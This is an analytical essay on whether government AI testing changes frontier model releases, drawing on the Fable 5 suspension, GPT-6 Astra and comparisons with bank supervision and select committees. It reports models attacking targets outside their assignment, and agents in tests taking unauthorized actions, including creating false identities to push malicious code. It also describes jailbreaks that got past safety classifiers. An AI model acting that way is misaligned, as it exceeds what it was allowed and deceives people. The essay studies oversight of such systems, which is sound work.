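| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some American organisations | Anthropic |
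| By 30 June | Anthropic trains a new classifier and CAISI tests it | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | Anthropic |

Fortune reported on 15 June that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic, or why it had tested the safeguards. If Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before 9 June, Anthropic launched the model knowing about the flaw, but if Amazon told it on 11 June, Anthropic had a day to respond.

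### Anthropic's account and the officials' account

On the evening of the directive, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to the statement, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic complied but objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a flaw.

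David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and the administration's former AI czar, gave the rival account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. In his account, the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks denied any link to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, which included a lawsuit against the Pentagon.

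Sacks's version is partly second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government. But Anthropic's statement doesn't rule it out, because the company didn't say whether officials had asked it to fix or withdraw the model before the directive arrived. The two sides could easily have come away from a call with different ideas of what Anthropic had refused, if officials demanded a repair and the company replied that the flaw was trivial.

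They also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's single demonstration of an attack. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Fable was "working as intended" for cyber defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). She said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, though it had chosen to show her the report. Sacks thought that a jailbreak that let people operate a cyberweapon was bound to be serious. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a more general reason for concern, which is that a government might well intervene if another technology posed a comparable risk and its safeguards were easy to defeat. That would justify worrying about a broad jailbreak of Fable, but the published descriptions of Amazon's method suggest a narrow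 one.

Anthropic said in its statement that the jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either benign answers or "minor findings" that gave no help specific to Mythos. Three days earlier, it had published AISI's account of a jailbreak that sometimes got Fable through several steps of an attack. Many readers would not call that finding minor, though Anthropic may have thought an older model could have done the same.

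A source told Semafor that the White House had also acted because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the source was right, the controls might have come even without Amazon's report, and the short gap between the report and the directive would make the report look more important than it was.

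### The new classifier and CAISI's verdict

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked with the government to train a new classifier so it could redeploy the model. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

This is strong evidence that the pressure changed the product, because the change went against a plan Anthropic had already stated. At launch Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and promised to block fewer harmless requests. Three weeks later it released a version that blocked more of them, to stop behaviour it still described as routine defensive work. Given that view, Anthropic would have had little reason to make the change on its own, at least so quickly. It might have patched the technique eventually, since it expected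 to keep updating its classifiers. But on 30 June it also proposed a scale for deciding which jailbreaks to deal with first, and one of the four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on that criterion.

The US government therefore took a product off the market for nearly three weeks, and probably changed one of its safeguards, after a finding by a private company, Amazon. Anthropic says the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, along with AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. Neither Anthropic nor Sacks traces the directive to anything government testers found. Neither links it to the British finding, although that was arguably more serious than Amazon's and Anthropic had published it on launch day. Amazon's report may have had more effect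 because of who delivered it. According to Semafor's source close to the White House, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration about the jailbreak. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with governments.

Government testing may have had more influence on the model's return. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If officials were waiting for CAISI's assessment before they lifted the controls, its work affected the date. It could have shortened the suspension by reassuring them, or lengthened it because the tests took time. Anthropic doesn't say that the assessment led officials to lift the controls.

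The verdict is known only through Anthropic, which needed to convince customers that the product was safe. Anthropic's wording leaves open whether CAISI's staff chose the phrase or just didn't object to it. That uncertainty disappeared as the story spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributed the verdict to CAISI but made clear that Anthropic had reported it. 9to5Google attributed the words directly to CAISI's researchers. CAISI was in a poor position to correct anyone because officials had reportedly told it shortly before to pause its public reports.

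If Anthropic reported the verdict accurately, the government's own testers at CAISI thought highly of the safeguards that other officials had considered too weak to leave on the market. CAISI may have tested the old safeguards only after the directive, or it may have tested them before and officials either didn't know its opinion or overruled it. In all of these cases, CAISI's favourable view did not prevent the suspension. The date of its first test would show whether officials could have taken that view into account.

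### GPT-6 Astra

The timing of a release or safeguard change proves little about the effect of government testing when the company had its own reasons to act, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach "Critical", a level of cyber capability that none of its models had reached. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

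AISI published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. According to The Next Web, AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The publication date doesn't show when OpenAI received these results. AISI's staff normally talk to the developer throughout a test, and they had a pre-release version, so OpenAI may well have known of the problem before 3 September. But testers can also keep studying an early version after the final one is released. The dates therefore don't show that the results reached OpenAI before the release, or that OpenAI changed anything because of them. AISI could settle the first question by publishing the date of its report, but only OpenAI could settle the second,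 by naming a change and explaining why it made it.

OpenAI's own assessment is enough to explain the restrictions. The company warned about Astra's cyber abilities almost four weeks before the release, and a company that has just given a model its highest cyber rating would probably limit access whether or not a government had tested it. AISI might have contributed to the warning if it had access to Astra by early August, but OpenAI presented the warning as its own judgement.

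AISI's published finding is also only loosely related to the restrictions. It concerned attacks the model carried out without being asked, while OpenAI limited what users could ask the model to do. The classifiers might stop some of those attacks, but a developer responding mainly to this finding would probably have focused on keeping the model within its instructions. If AISI influenced the restrictions, it was more likely through results about the model's general hacking ability.

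### Models that developers held back themselves

On the day AISI published its Astra findings, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the report, which Reuters relayed, internal tests had shown that the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This closely resembles the fault AISI had found in Astra, so someone comparing the two could easily conclude that AISI's finding had stopped the release.

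The order of events doesn't support that conclusion. OpenAI must have decided to shelve the model before the Journal reported it, so the publication of AISI's findings did not cause the decision. A private warning from AISI earlier in September could have caused it, or could have led OpenAI to test the successor more thoroughly for the same fault. But both the press report and OpenAI's testimony to Parliament pointed to the company's own work. One describes a model that refuses too little and the other a model that exceeds its instructions, so the company may have found both problems.

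Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to show that a company could restrain itself. His statement does not give the original launch date or rule out that an outside tester raised the concerns.

Anthropic's decision in April to limit Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners is better documented. The company attributes it to a sudden improvement in the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic measures that ability in its own tests, where the improvement would have been hard to miss.

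Developers therefore delay and restrict models for their own reasons, even at considerable commercial cost. This raises the chance that a delay after a government test would have happened without the test. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the companies may not have disclosed a government finding that contributed to their decisions. This possibility matters less for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI confirmed the government's request.

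### Short tests and fixed launch dates

The Fable 5 suspension shows roughly how long a repair takes, and therefore what a late finding can change. Anthropic had a new classifier trained, tested and ready 18 days after the directive. It spent part of that time reviewing Amazon's evidence with the government, so the repair itself might take a determined company a week or two. But Anthropic was working under extreme pressure, with its best product switched off.

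Anthropic would probably have struggled to train and check a classifier against AISI's jailbreak by 9 June, even working as fast as it did in late June. It could instead have postponed the launch, restricted the first customers, blocked a wider range of requests or told users about the weakness, which would have taken the least effort.

Anthropic had already chosen to launch sooner with classifiers set to block many harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". After the launch, the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier. A developer that has accepted a cruder safeguard to avoid such a delay is unlikely to wait because of a tester's interim result, unless the result is alarming.

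Broad classifiers also affect how a developer interprets later findings. Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a precaution and calls them a "safety margin". When a jailbreak unlocks only those requests, the company treats it as minor, because the classifiers still block the dangerous ones. This is reasonable if the company has drawn the boundary between harmless and dangerous requests correctly. But testers may have to get past the whole margin before the company considers a finding urgent, and a test of two or three days may not be long enough to do that.

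AISI's test of Fable was probably too short to show whether the safeguards met Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic expected its cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. AISI had spent only about that long on them when the model came out, and was still modifying its attack. It had not completed a universal jailbreak by 9 June, but that was fairly weak evidence that none would appear by the end of the month. On 30 June Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found one.

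Short tests make it easy to underestimate a tester's influence. A developer that launches on schedule two days after receiving a finding may have ignored it, or may have started a repair that will take three weeks. Anthropic said at launch that it would keep working with AISI on the cyber safeguards, so some of AISI's influence on Fable 5 could have come later in the summer. But Anthropic mentions only Amazon's report in its account of the classifier it trained in June, and doesn't say whether the new version also stops AISI's attack.

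More time before launch would help with both the repairs and the evidence. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer give the government up to 30 days with a covered model, which is long enough for a repair like the one in June. After the suspension, Anthropic also promised to give American testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with them. If it keeps those promises, testers could report a flaw while the safeguards are still changing and then check the repair before launch. But Anthropic's engineers will be changing the safeguards for their own reasons during the same weeks, so an outsider who sees only the finished model will still need the dates of the reports to tell whose finding led to which change.

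## What comparing tested and untested cases can show

Dates can help explain a single release. With enough releases, an investigator could instead ask whether developers change government-tested models more often than untested ones. Medical researchers similarly compare lung cancer rates in smokers and non-smokers to estimate how many cases among smokers are due to smoking. The comparison requires only a reliable count of changes in each group, not a leaked finding or company memo.

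### The share of changes owed to testing

Here is an example with invented figures. Governments test 100 models before launch and leave 100 others alone. Developers make a late change to the safeguards of 80 tested models and 60 untested ones. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 60 of the tested models would have changed without a test. Testing therefore accounts for 20 of the 80 changes, or 25%. The general formula is:

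share of changes owed to testing = 1 − P(change | untested) / P(change | tested)

P(change | tested) is the probability that a developer changes a tested model, and P(change | untested) is the same probability for an untested one. With values of 0.80 and 0.60 respectively, the share is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25.

The formula can't show which 20 models changed because of testing. It also measures only what testing added, which may be less than what the testers found. They may have reported flaws in many of the other 60 models, but the formula excludes those repairs because they had another sufficient cause or would have come a little later anyway.

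The calculation assumes that testing never prevents a change. But it might, since a company that planned to tighten a classifier could drop the plan after government testers failed to break the existing one. If that happened with ten models, only 50 of the 80 changes would have happened anyway, and testing would have caused the other 30, or 37.5%. Without the assumption, the counts show only that testing caused between 25% and 50% of the changes. It can't have caused more than 40 of the 80 changes, because only 40 of the tested models would have stayed the same without it.

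The assumption that the groups are otherwise alike is much harder to defend. In the next table, testing has no effect. Developers change 90% of risky models and 40% of ordinary ones whether or not a government tests them, but the testers mostly choose risky models.

| Invented figures | Risky models | Ordinary models | All models changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tested | 72 of 80 changed | 8 of 20 changed | 80 |
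| 100 untested | 36 of 40 changed | 24 of 60 changed | 60 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 25% as the share of changes caused by testing, although the true share is zero. An investigator who compared risky models only with other risky models would find the same 90% rate in the tested and untested groups and see that testing had no effect. But this comparison requires knowing which models were risky, and developers know far more about that than outsiders do.

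AISI seems to choose the models it tests in roughly this way. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI can test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a sensible use of limited staff, but a company that has just built such a model also has the most reason to strengthen its safeguards without being asked.

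The comparison can also make testing look less useful than it is, because developers may apply what they learn from one government test to their next model, which the government never tests. If only 40% of the untested models in the first example would have changed without any government testing, the true share is 50%, twice what the formula gives.

### Counting the flaws a company already knew about

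An investigator could also compare a tester's report with the company's own list of known flaws, which requires only a single release and no untested group. If the tester reports 20 flaws and the company had already logged 12 of them, at most eight were new to the company.

Eight is a maximum because the company might have found some of these flaws itself before launch. Suppose its records show that its staff usually find a quarter of the outstanding flaws in the last two weeks. They would probably have found two of the eight, leaving six that the company needed outside help to find. If private testers reported three of those six, the government's own contribution falls to three.

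The measure counts discoveries, so it can miss other kinds of influence. A company may have logged a flaw in March, judged it too minor to fix, and changed its mind in May when a government tester showed how to exploit it. That flaw would be among the 12 even though the testing changed the release. An investigator should therefore record both whether the company knew of each flaw and what it had decided to do about it.

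The company also has to record the date of its list before it reads the tester's report. Otherwise, staff may sincerely believe they already knew about a flaw they had only half noticed. Someone must then decide when two descriptions refer to the same flaw. Two jailbreaks with different wording can exploit the same gap in a classifier, but a company that treated loosely similar descriptions as the same flaw could make almost any report look redundant.

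None of this is expensive, and a trusted third party could do the matching without publishing any jailbreaks. But neither OpenAI's system cards nor Anthropic's 2025 post shows how many of AISI's attacks the company's own staff or private testers had already found.

### Open-weight models and the American tests

In August 2026 the White House created what looks like an untested group. On 4 August, officials told the leading companies that the voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409 would cover only closed models, which developers keep under their own control, and not open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported the exemption for Chinese models, and *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that it also applied to American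 ones. Both articles relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Officials probably exempted open models to help American companies compete with China, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). That makes the comparison a little more promising. If they had exempted open models because they considered them safe, the two groups would have differed in risk from the start.

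Unfortunately, open and closed models differ in risk regardless of testing. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A closed model released in September is therefore likely to be more dangerous than an open one released that week, and its developer has more reason to restrict it. An investigator could match each open model with an older closed one of similar ability, but a closed model from the spring predates the new framework, and CAISI or AISI may well have tested it under earlier agreements.

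Developers of open and closed models also have different changes available to them. The developer of a closed model can add a classifier, ban an account or limit access to approved customers, and can fix the product after launch. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't take it back, and users can train away its refusals. If closed models received more late changes to their classifiers than open models did, this might only show that their developers had classifiers to change.

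Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that independent tests found Chinese open models "far easier to jailbreak" than American models. This difference doesn't show that government testing made American models harder to jailbreak, because American and Chinese companies also have different customers, budgets and laws. The August framework can't explain weaknesses that CAISI had already described in its evaluations of DeepSeek. CAISI's earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic might have contributed to the gap, but so might the companies' own work on safeguards.

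It would be better to measure how each group changed after August. For example, if the share of models with late safeguard changes rose from 50% to 80% among closed models and from 30% to 40% among open ones, the increase was 20 percentage points larger for closed models. Subtracting the increase among open models removes any permanent difference between the groups and any trend that affects both equally, but not the effect of an event that mainly affected one group. In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies make mainly closed models, and the break-ins gave them an urgent reason to tighten their safeguards just as the framework took effect.

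It is also hard to tell which models belong in each group. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They thought it might not cover Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes Grok, because only models with state-of-the-art hacking skills qualify. But Musk's AI company had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, so the government may still have tested a model that falls outside the August framework.

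The requirement for state-of-the-art skills could eventually allow a much fairer comparison. A closed model that scores just above the threshold should be very similar to one that scores just below it, except that the government asks to test only the higher-scoring one. If developers changed models just above the threshold much more often than those just below it, testing would be a likely reason. For now the threshold is classified, and there may be no more than one or two models near it in a year.

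### The American request for first access

A second comparison became possible on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

Politico reported a likely explanation on 24 September. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge wrote that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the government wanted to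 secure American systems first and had followed this policy "with every new frontier model".

The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that others in the British government played down the effect. The confirmation is valuable because Britain had little to gain from admitting that its institute could lose access.

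On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the policy, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that AISI would keep its early access. When Bloomberg asked whether this would last, he said he was very confident about the latest generation of models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about permanence, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

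A gap in access is more useful to investigators if Washington imposed it than if AISI or a developer chose it. If AISI skips a model because it looks harmless, or a company withholds one because it is embarrassed by it, the untested model is unusual from the start. If a government withheld every new model from testing for a time, the reason would be unrelated to any one model's flaws, and investigators could compare the same companies before, during and after the interruption.

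The September episode falls well short of this. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so the request didn't keep every new model from AISI. Perhaps the Americans had finished with Astra in time to let AISI test it, or OpenAI had given AISI access before anyone made the request. ITPro connects the request with three models launched on 22 September (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), but neither company confirmed whether it had withheld them. Mythos 5.1 is the only model AISI is known to have missed.

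Mythos 5.1 is a poor example of an untested model, because American organisations had access to it before its release. Comparing it with Astra could show at most what British testing added to American testing. AISI never saw Mythos 5.1, but it had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic may have carried over improvements that began with AISI's findings. If Mythos 5.1 turned out to have excellent safeguards, AISI might therefore deserve part of the credit.

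American policy could also have affected the release directly. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the government to include others. The policy that kept the model from AISI may also have kept it from other foreign organisations. This explanation is simpler than supposing that Anthropic restricted the model because AISI hadn't tested it, or that missing AISI's test made no difference because the launch was cautious anyway.

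AISI did test a pre-release version of another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the model completed a hacking test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50. AISI had expected the test to remain useful for months. OpenAI said it released the model with stricter safeguards on riskier cyber requests and an extra security review for users who wanted broader access.

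Comparing this with Mythos 5.1 doesn't show that AISI's test led to the stricter safeguards, because both companies limited access to their models' most dangerous abilities, one with a British test and the other without. In the published account, OpenAI doesn't attribute its safeguards to AISI's result, and it had already restricted the first Astra after rating the model's cyber abilities as critical. Because developers have a record of holding back models for their own reasons, a comparison between two models provides almost no evidence that a test changed a release.

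AISI could still learn something from publicly released models that it had not tested before launch. Its staff could attack each one for a fixed number of hours and count the serious flaws, then do the same with released models they had tested beforehand. If the models not tested before launch consistently had more flaws, AISI would have some evidence that early access matters. The comparison would work best if a second team attacked the models, because staff who had already spent weeks with a model would know where to look.

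### Why harder jailbreaks don't prove that AISI helped

According to AISI's December 2025 report, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. This is good evidence that some safeguards improved.

But the trend doesn't show how the same companies would have done without AISI, and they were also doing their own security work. Suppose the time rose from 20 minutes to five hours at companies that worked with AISI, and from 20 minutes to four hours at similar companies that didn't. On these invented figures, AISI could claim credit for about one hour of the improvement. If the second group had also reached five hours, AISI could claim none, though its own chart would look the same.

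The testers changed as well as the models. Experts who have broken ten systems should be faster at breaking the eleventh, so a rise from minutes to hours may understate how much the safeguards improved. But a new kind of safeguard may slow testers only until they learn how it works. AISI could separate these effects by asking its current staff to attack an old model again, if the developer had kept the old safeguards running.

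Results from 2026 show why it is risky to judge AISI by this measure. Its staff took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and often only hours to find new ones in GPT-5.6. AISI was still reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, but these figures don't suggest that they were still getting much harder to find. Concluding that AISI had stopped helping would be unfair, since its testers may have improved as fast as the safeguards, and crediting AISI with the earlier rise is just as unsafe.

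Comparing subject areas within one model would control for some of this. If AISI attacked a model's biology safeguards but not its fraud safeguards, and only the biology safeguards improved, the company's general progress couldn't explain the difference. But the company's priorities still could, because developers and governments both worry most about biological and cyber attacks, so AISI tends to test the safeguards that a developer would strengthen first anyway.

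### What bank supervision shows

Researchers have measured the influence of confidential government scrutiny in banking. American bank examiners discuss most of their findings privately with the bank, and they give extra attention to banks that worry them. A simple comparison could therefore make supervision look harmful, because the banks that get the most attention would also have the most problems.

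Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, solved this by using differences in supervision that depended on where a bank was located. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 regional districts. Using records of how supervisors spent their time, the researchers showed that the largest banks in each district received more attention than their size, complexity and risk would explain. A bank might be among the five largest in a district with few big banks, while a bank of the same size ranked far lower in another district. The researchers matched such banks and compared their results.

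The banks that ranked near the top of their district held safer loans. Their results were less volatile and suffered less when the industry did badly, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is fairly persuasive evidence that closer supervision reduced risk, because a bank's rank among its neighbours should have little other effect on how safely it lends. The researchers didn't have to trace any private finding to a particular decision.

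The time AISI spends on each model also varies, but mostly for a reason that biases the comparison. Its early account describes a system in which a surprising result leads to a longer test, so the models that receive the most attention are the ones that look most dangerous. Launch dates might provide a fairer comparison. When two companies launch models in the same week, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 22 September, AISI's staff may have fewer hours for each. A model that received a short test only because a rival launched at the same time is much like a bank that ranked low only because it had large neighbours. If AISI recorded the hours it spent on each model, it could check whether developers made fewer changes after tests shortened by overlapping launches.

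An investigator would need many more models to get a reliable answer. With five models in each group, four changed models in the tested group and three in the untested group would give the same 25% share as the 80 and 60 in the first example. But if testing had no effect and developers changed 70% of all models, the tested group would still have more changed models about 36% of the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 60% at the usual standard of statistical significance, an investigator would need about 80 models in each group. AISI had tested "over 30" in total when Narayan last gave a figure, and many came from the same few companies.

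Banks also publish regular accounts in a common format, so researchers can measure loan losses and profits the same way for every bank. But each AI developer decides what to include in its system cards. One company may describe a repair as a redesign, another may describe the same repair as a routine update, and a third may not mention it.

Even with better data, the banking result might not carry over, because bank supervisors can order a bank to correct a dangerous practice, fine it or restrict its business, and AISI and CAISI cannot do any of this to a developer. A banker who receives a private warning knows that a formal order may follow, which probably explains part of the effect. AISI's and CAISI's findings could therefore be as good as a bank examiner's and still have much less influence.

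### What select committees show about advice without a veto

British select committees are closer to AI testers in this respect. These groups of members of Parliament investigate government departments and make recommendations, but they can't force a minister to follow them. In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton studied the work of seven House of Commons committees from 1997 to 2010. They classified the committees' recommendations, compared them with the government's replies and later actions, and interviewed people involved.

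The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations and implemented a similar proportion. About a third of the recommendations that called for significant policy changes succeeded. Advisers who have no veto can therefore have their advice followed fairly often, even when they ask for substantial changes.

These figures are acceptance rates, so they don't measure how often the committees changed policy. A committee may recommend something that ministers were already planning, perhaps because it heard about the plan from a witness. Russell and Benton had no comparison group of similar policies that committees had ignored, so they had no figure for P(change | untested). If ministers would have adopted half of the accepted proposals anyway, the committees changed policy with only about 20% of their recommendations.

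The count can also miss influence. Russell and Benton's interviewees described ministers and officials preparing policy with a future committee hearing in mind. If a department drops a weak proposal because it expects awkward questions, the committee never makes a recommendation that could be counted. Similarly, AI developers who expect AISI to test a model may fix a flaw beforehand, and neither an acceptance rate nor a list of reported flaws would include that fix.

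| | Bank supervision | Select committees | Government AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Many banks over many years | Thousands of recommendations | A few dozen models |
| Comparison group | Similar banks that received less attention | None | Models that differ in risk and type |
| Record of the response | Accounts in a common format | Published government replies | Whatever the developer discloses |
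| Power to compel | Yes | No | No |

AISI could copy the committees' method more easily than the banking study's. It could publish how many changes it recommended each year and how many the developers made before launch, without naming a model or describing a flaw. With a few dozen models and several findings for each, it might soon have more than 100 cases to count. Findings from the same test would be related, so an investigator would learn less from 100 of them than from 100 separate releases.

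The comparison with committees may still make AI testing look more influential than it is. A committee publishes its recommendation and the government is expected to respond publicly, so a minister who rejects sensible advice has to explain why. A developer that rejects AISI's advice usually has to explain why only to AISI, which needs the developer's cooperation for the next test.

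## Can quiet influence be told apart from an unfounded claim?

Outsiders often have little evidence except a statement that testing helped, because the findings are secret and there are few releases to compare. The statement may describe quiet influence, a real change that left almost no public trace, or it may be an unfounded claim about a release that would have been the same without the test.

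Suppose a tester and a developer are each 95% likely to say "testing helped" whether or not it did. Each statement then has a likelihood ratio of 95/95, or 1, so an observer who initially thought there was a 30% chance that testing helped should still think so after hearing both. This problem differs from circular citation because the agreement would be worthless as evidence even if neither had read the other's statement.

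Real statements are probably not quite this uninformative. How informative they are depends on what the speaker stands to gain or lose, which economists study as "cheap talk."

### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk is communication that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, binds nobody and can't be verified by an outsider. Its credibility and its results depend largely on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both some economists' assumption that it generally leads to efficient results and others' assumption that nobody should ever believe it.

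In the worst case, the speaker sends the same message whatever the truth is, and the listener ignores it. *Signaling Games* (2007) calls this a babbling equilibrium. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information, and some games have no other kind. This happens, for example, when the speaker always wants the same response from the listener.

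Public claims about testing resemble that example. AISI wants Parliament's support whether or not its last test changed a release. The British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so AISI now has more to lose by admitting that a test made no difference. A developer that prefers voluntary to compulsory testing also wants the public to believe that voluntary testing works.

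The same people have better reasons to be accurate in private. When AISI tells a developer about a jailbreak, both sides normally want to fix the most dangerous flaws first, and engineers would soon stop listening to testers who exaggerated. According to the MIT notes, some shared interest of this kind can make cheap talk informative. AISI's confidential reports may therefore be much more reliable than public statements about their effect, even if the same staff help write both.

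### What makes a claim worth believing

A claim is better evidence if it would be risky to make when false. A speaker who cares only about the consequences will make a false claim when:

gain from being believed > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose, with invented figures, that an official gains 10 points from being believed and loses 40 if someone exposes a false claim. A vague claim, if false, has a 1% chance of exposure. The expected loss is 0.4 points, so the official will make the claim whether or not it is true. A specific claim, if false, has a 50% chance of exposure. The expected loss is 20 points, so the official will make the claim only if it is true.

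If the findings are secret and nobody outside the institute and the company can read the file, the chance of exposing even a specific falsehood might fall to 5%. The expected loss is then only 2 points, so the official again has an incentive to make the claim whether or not it is true. Secrecy therefore weakens the evidence both by hiding the documents and by making false statements safer. Letting a reviewer read the file in confidence would raise the chance of exposure without making the findings public.

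An expensive claim isn't necessarily credible if it would cost every speaker the same. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies speakers who can waste money as well as talk, which can let them communicate more. This works when speakers who know different things also value being believed differently. If a government wanted a reputation for influence equally badly whether or not it had changed a release, it could pay for a lavish report in either case, so the report wouldn't be evidence of influence.

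A speaker who doesn't know the facts is also less likely to make specific claims. *Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) models a situation in which some speakers know nothing but talk anyway, and these speakers never send certain messages. Listeners who hear one of those messages know that the speaker has real information. A minister who had never seen a finding could still say that testing leads to "tangible changes". He would be unlikely to say that AISI reported a jailbreak on 2 June, the developer changed a classifier on 5 June and the attack failed on 9 June. A minister repeating his department's standard text would not invent those dates, although a determined liar could.

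Some claims are specific about what testing found but not about what developers changed as a result. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" through pre-deployment testing and link to the annual report of its parent department. A number is easier to disprove than "tangible changes", because anyone with access to the findings could count them. But the claim would still be true if the developers had already known about every flaw, or had fixed none of them.

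Statements against the speaker's interest are usually the most credible, and AISI has made some. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes 122 cyber test runs that AISI carried out in late July. In ten of them, AI agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. One agent created false online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the episode reflected badly on its own precautions as well as on the models. AISI's willingness to document this is a reason to trust its descriptions of its tests, but it isn't evidence about whether those tests changed a release.

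The equivalent admission about influence would be that a test made no difference. Suppose AISI claims influence in 90% of the cases where it had some and 90% of the cases where it had none. Its claims would have a likelihood ratio of 1. If it became more candid and claimed influence in only 45% of the cases where it had none, the ratio would rise to 2, and each claim would be better evidence.

### Anticipatory influence and the clean test

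A developer may also change its product before the testers arrive. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich described this kind of influence as the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust what they do to the response they expect, so someone can influence them without doing anything. Ministers do this when they prepare a policy with a select committee hearing in mind.

AI testing may have its strongest effect before the test begins, when the developer prepares for it. Suppose a developer knows that AISI will attack its biology safeguards in May, so it spends April looking for jailbreaks and fixing them. AISI finds nothing, and the developer launches on the planned day with the planned safeguards. The test leads to no finding, repair or delay that anyone could discover, although the public gets a safer product because of AISI.

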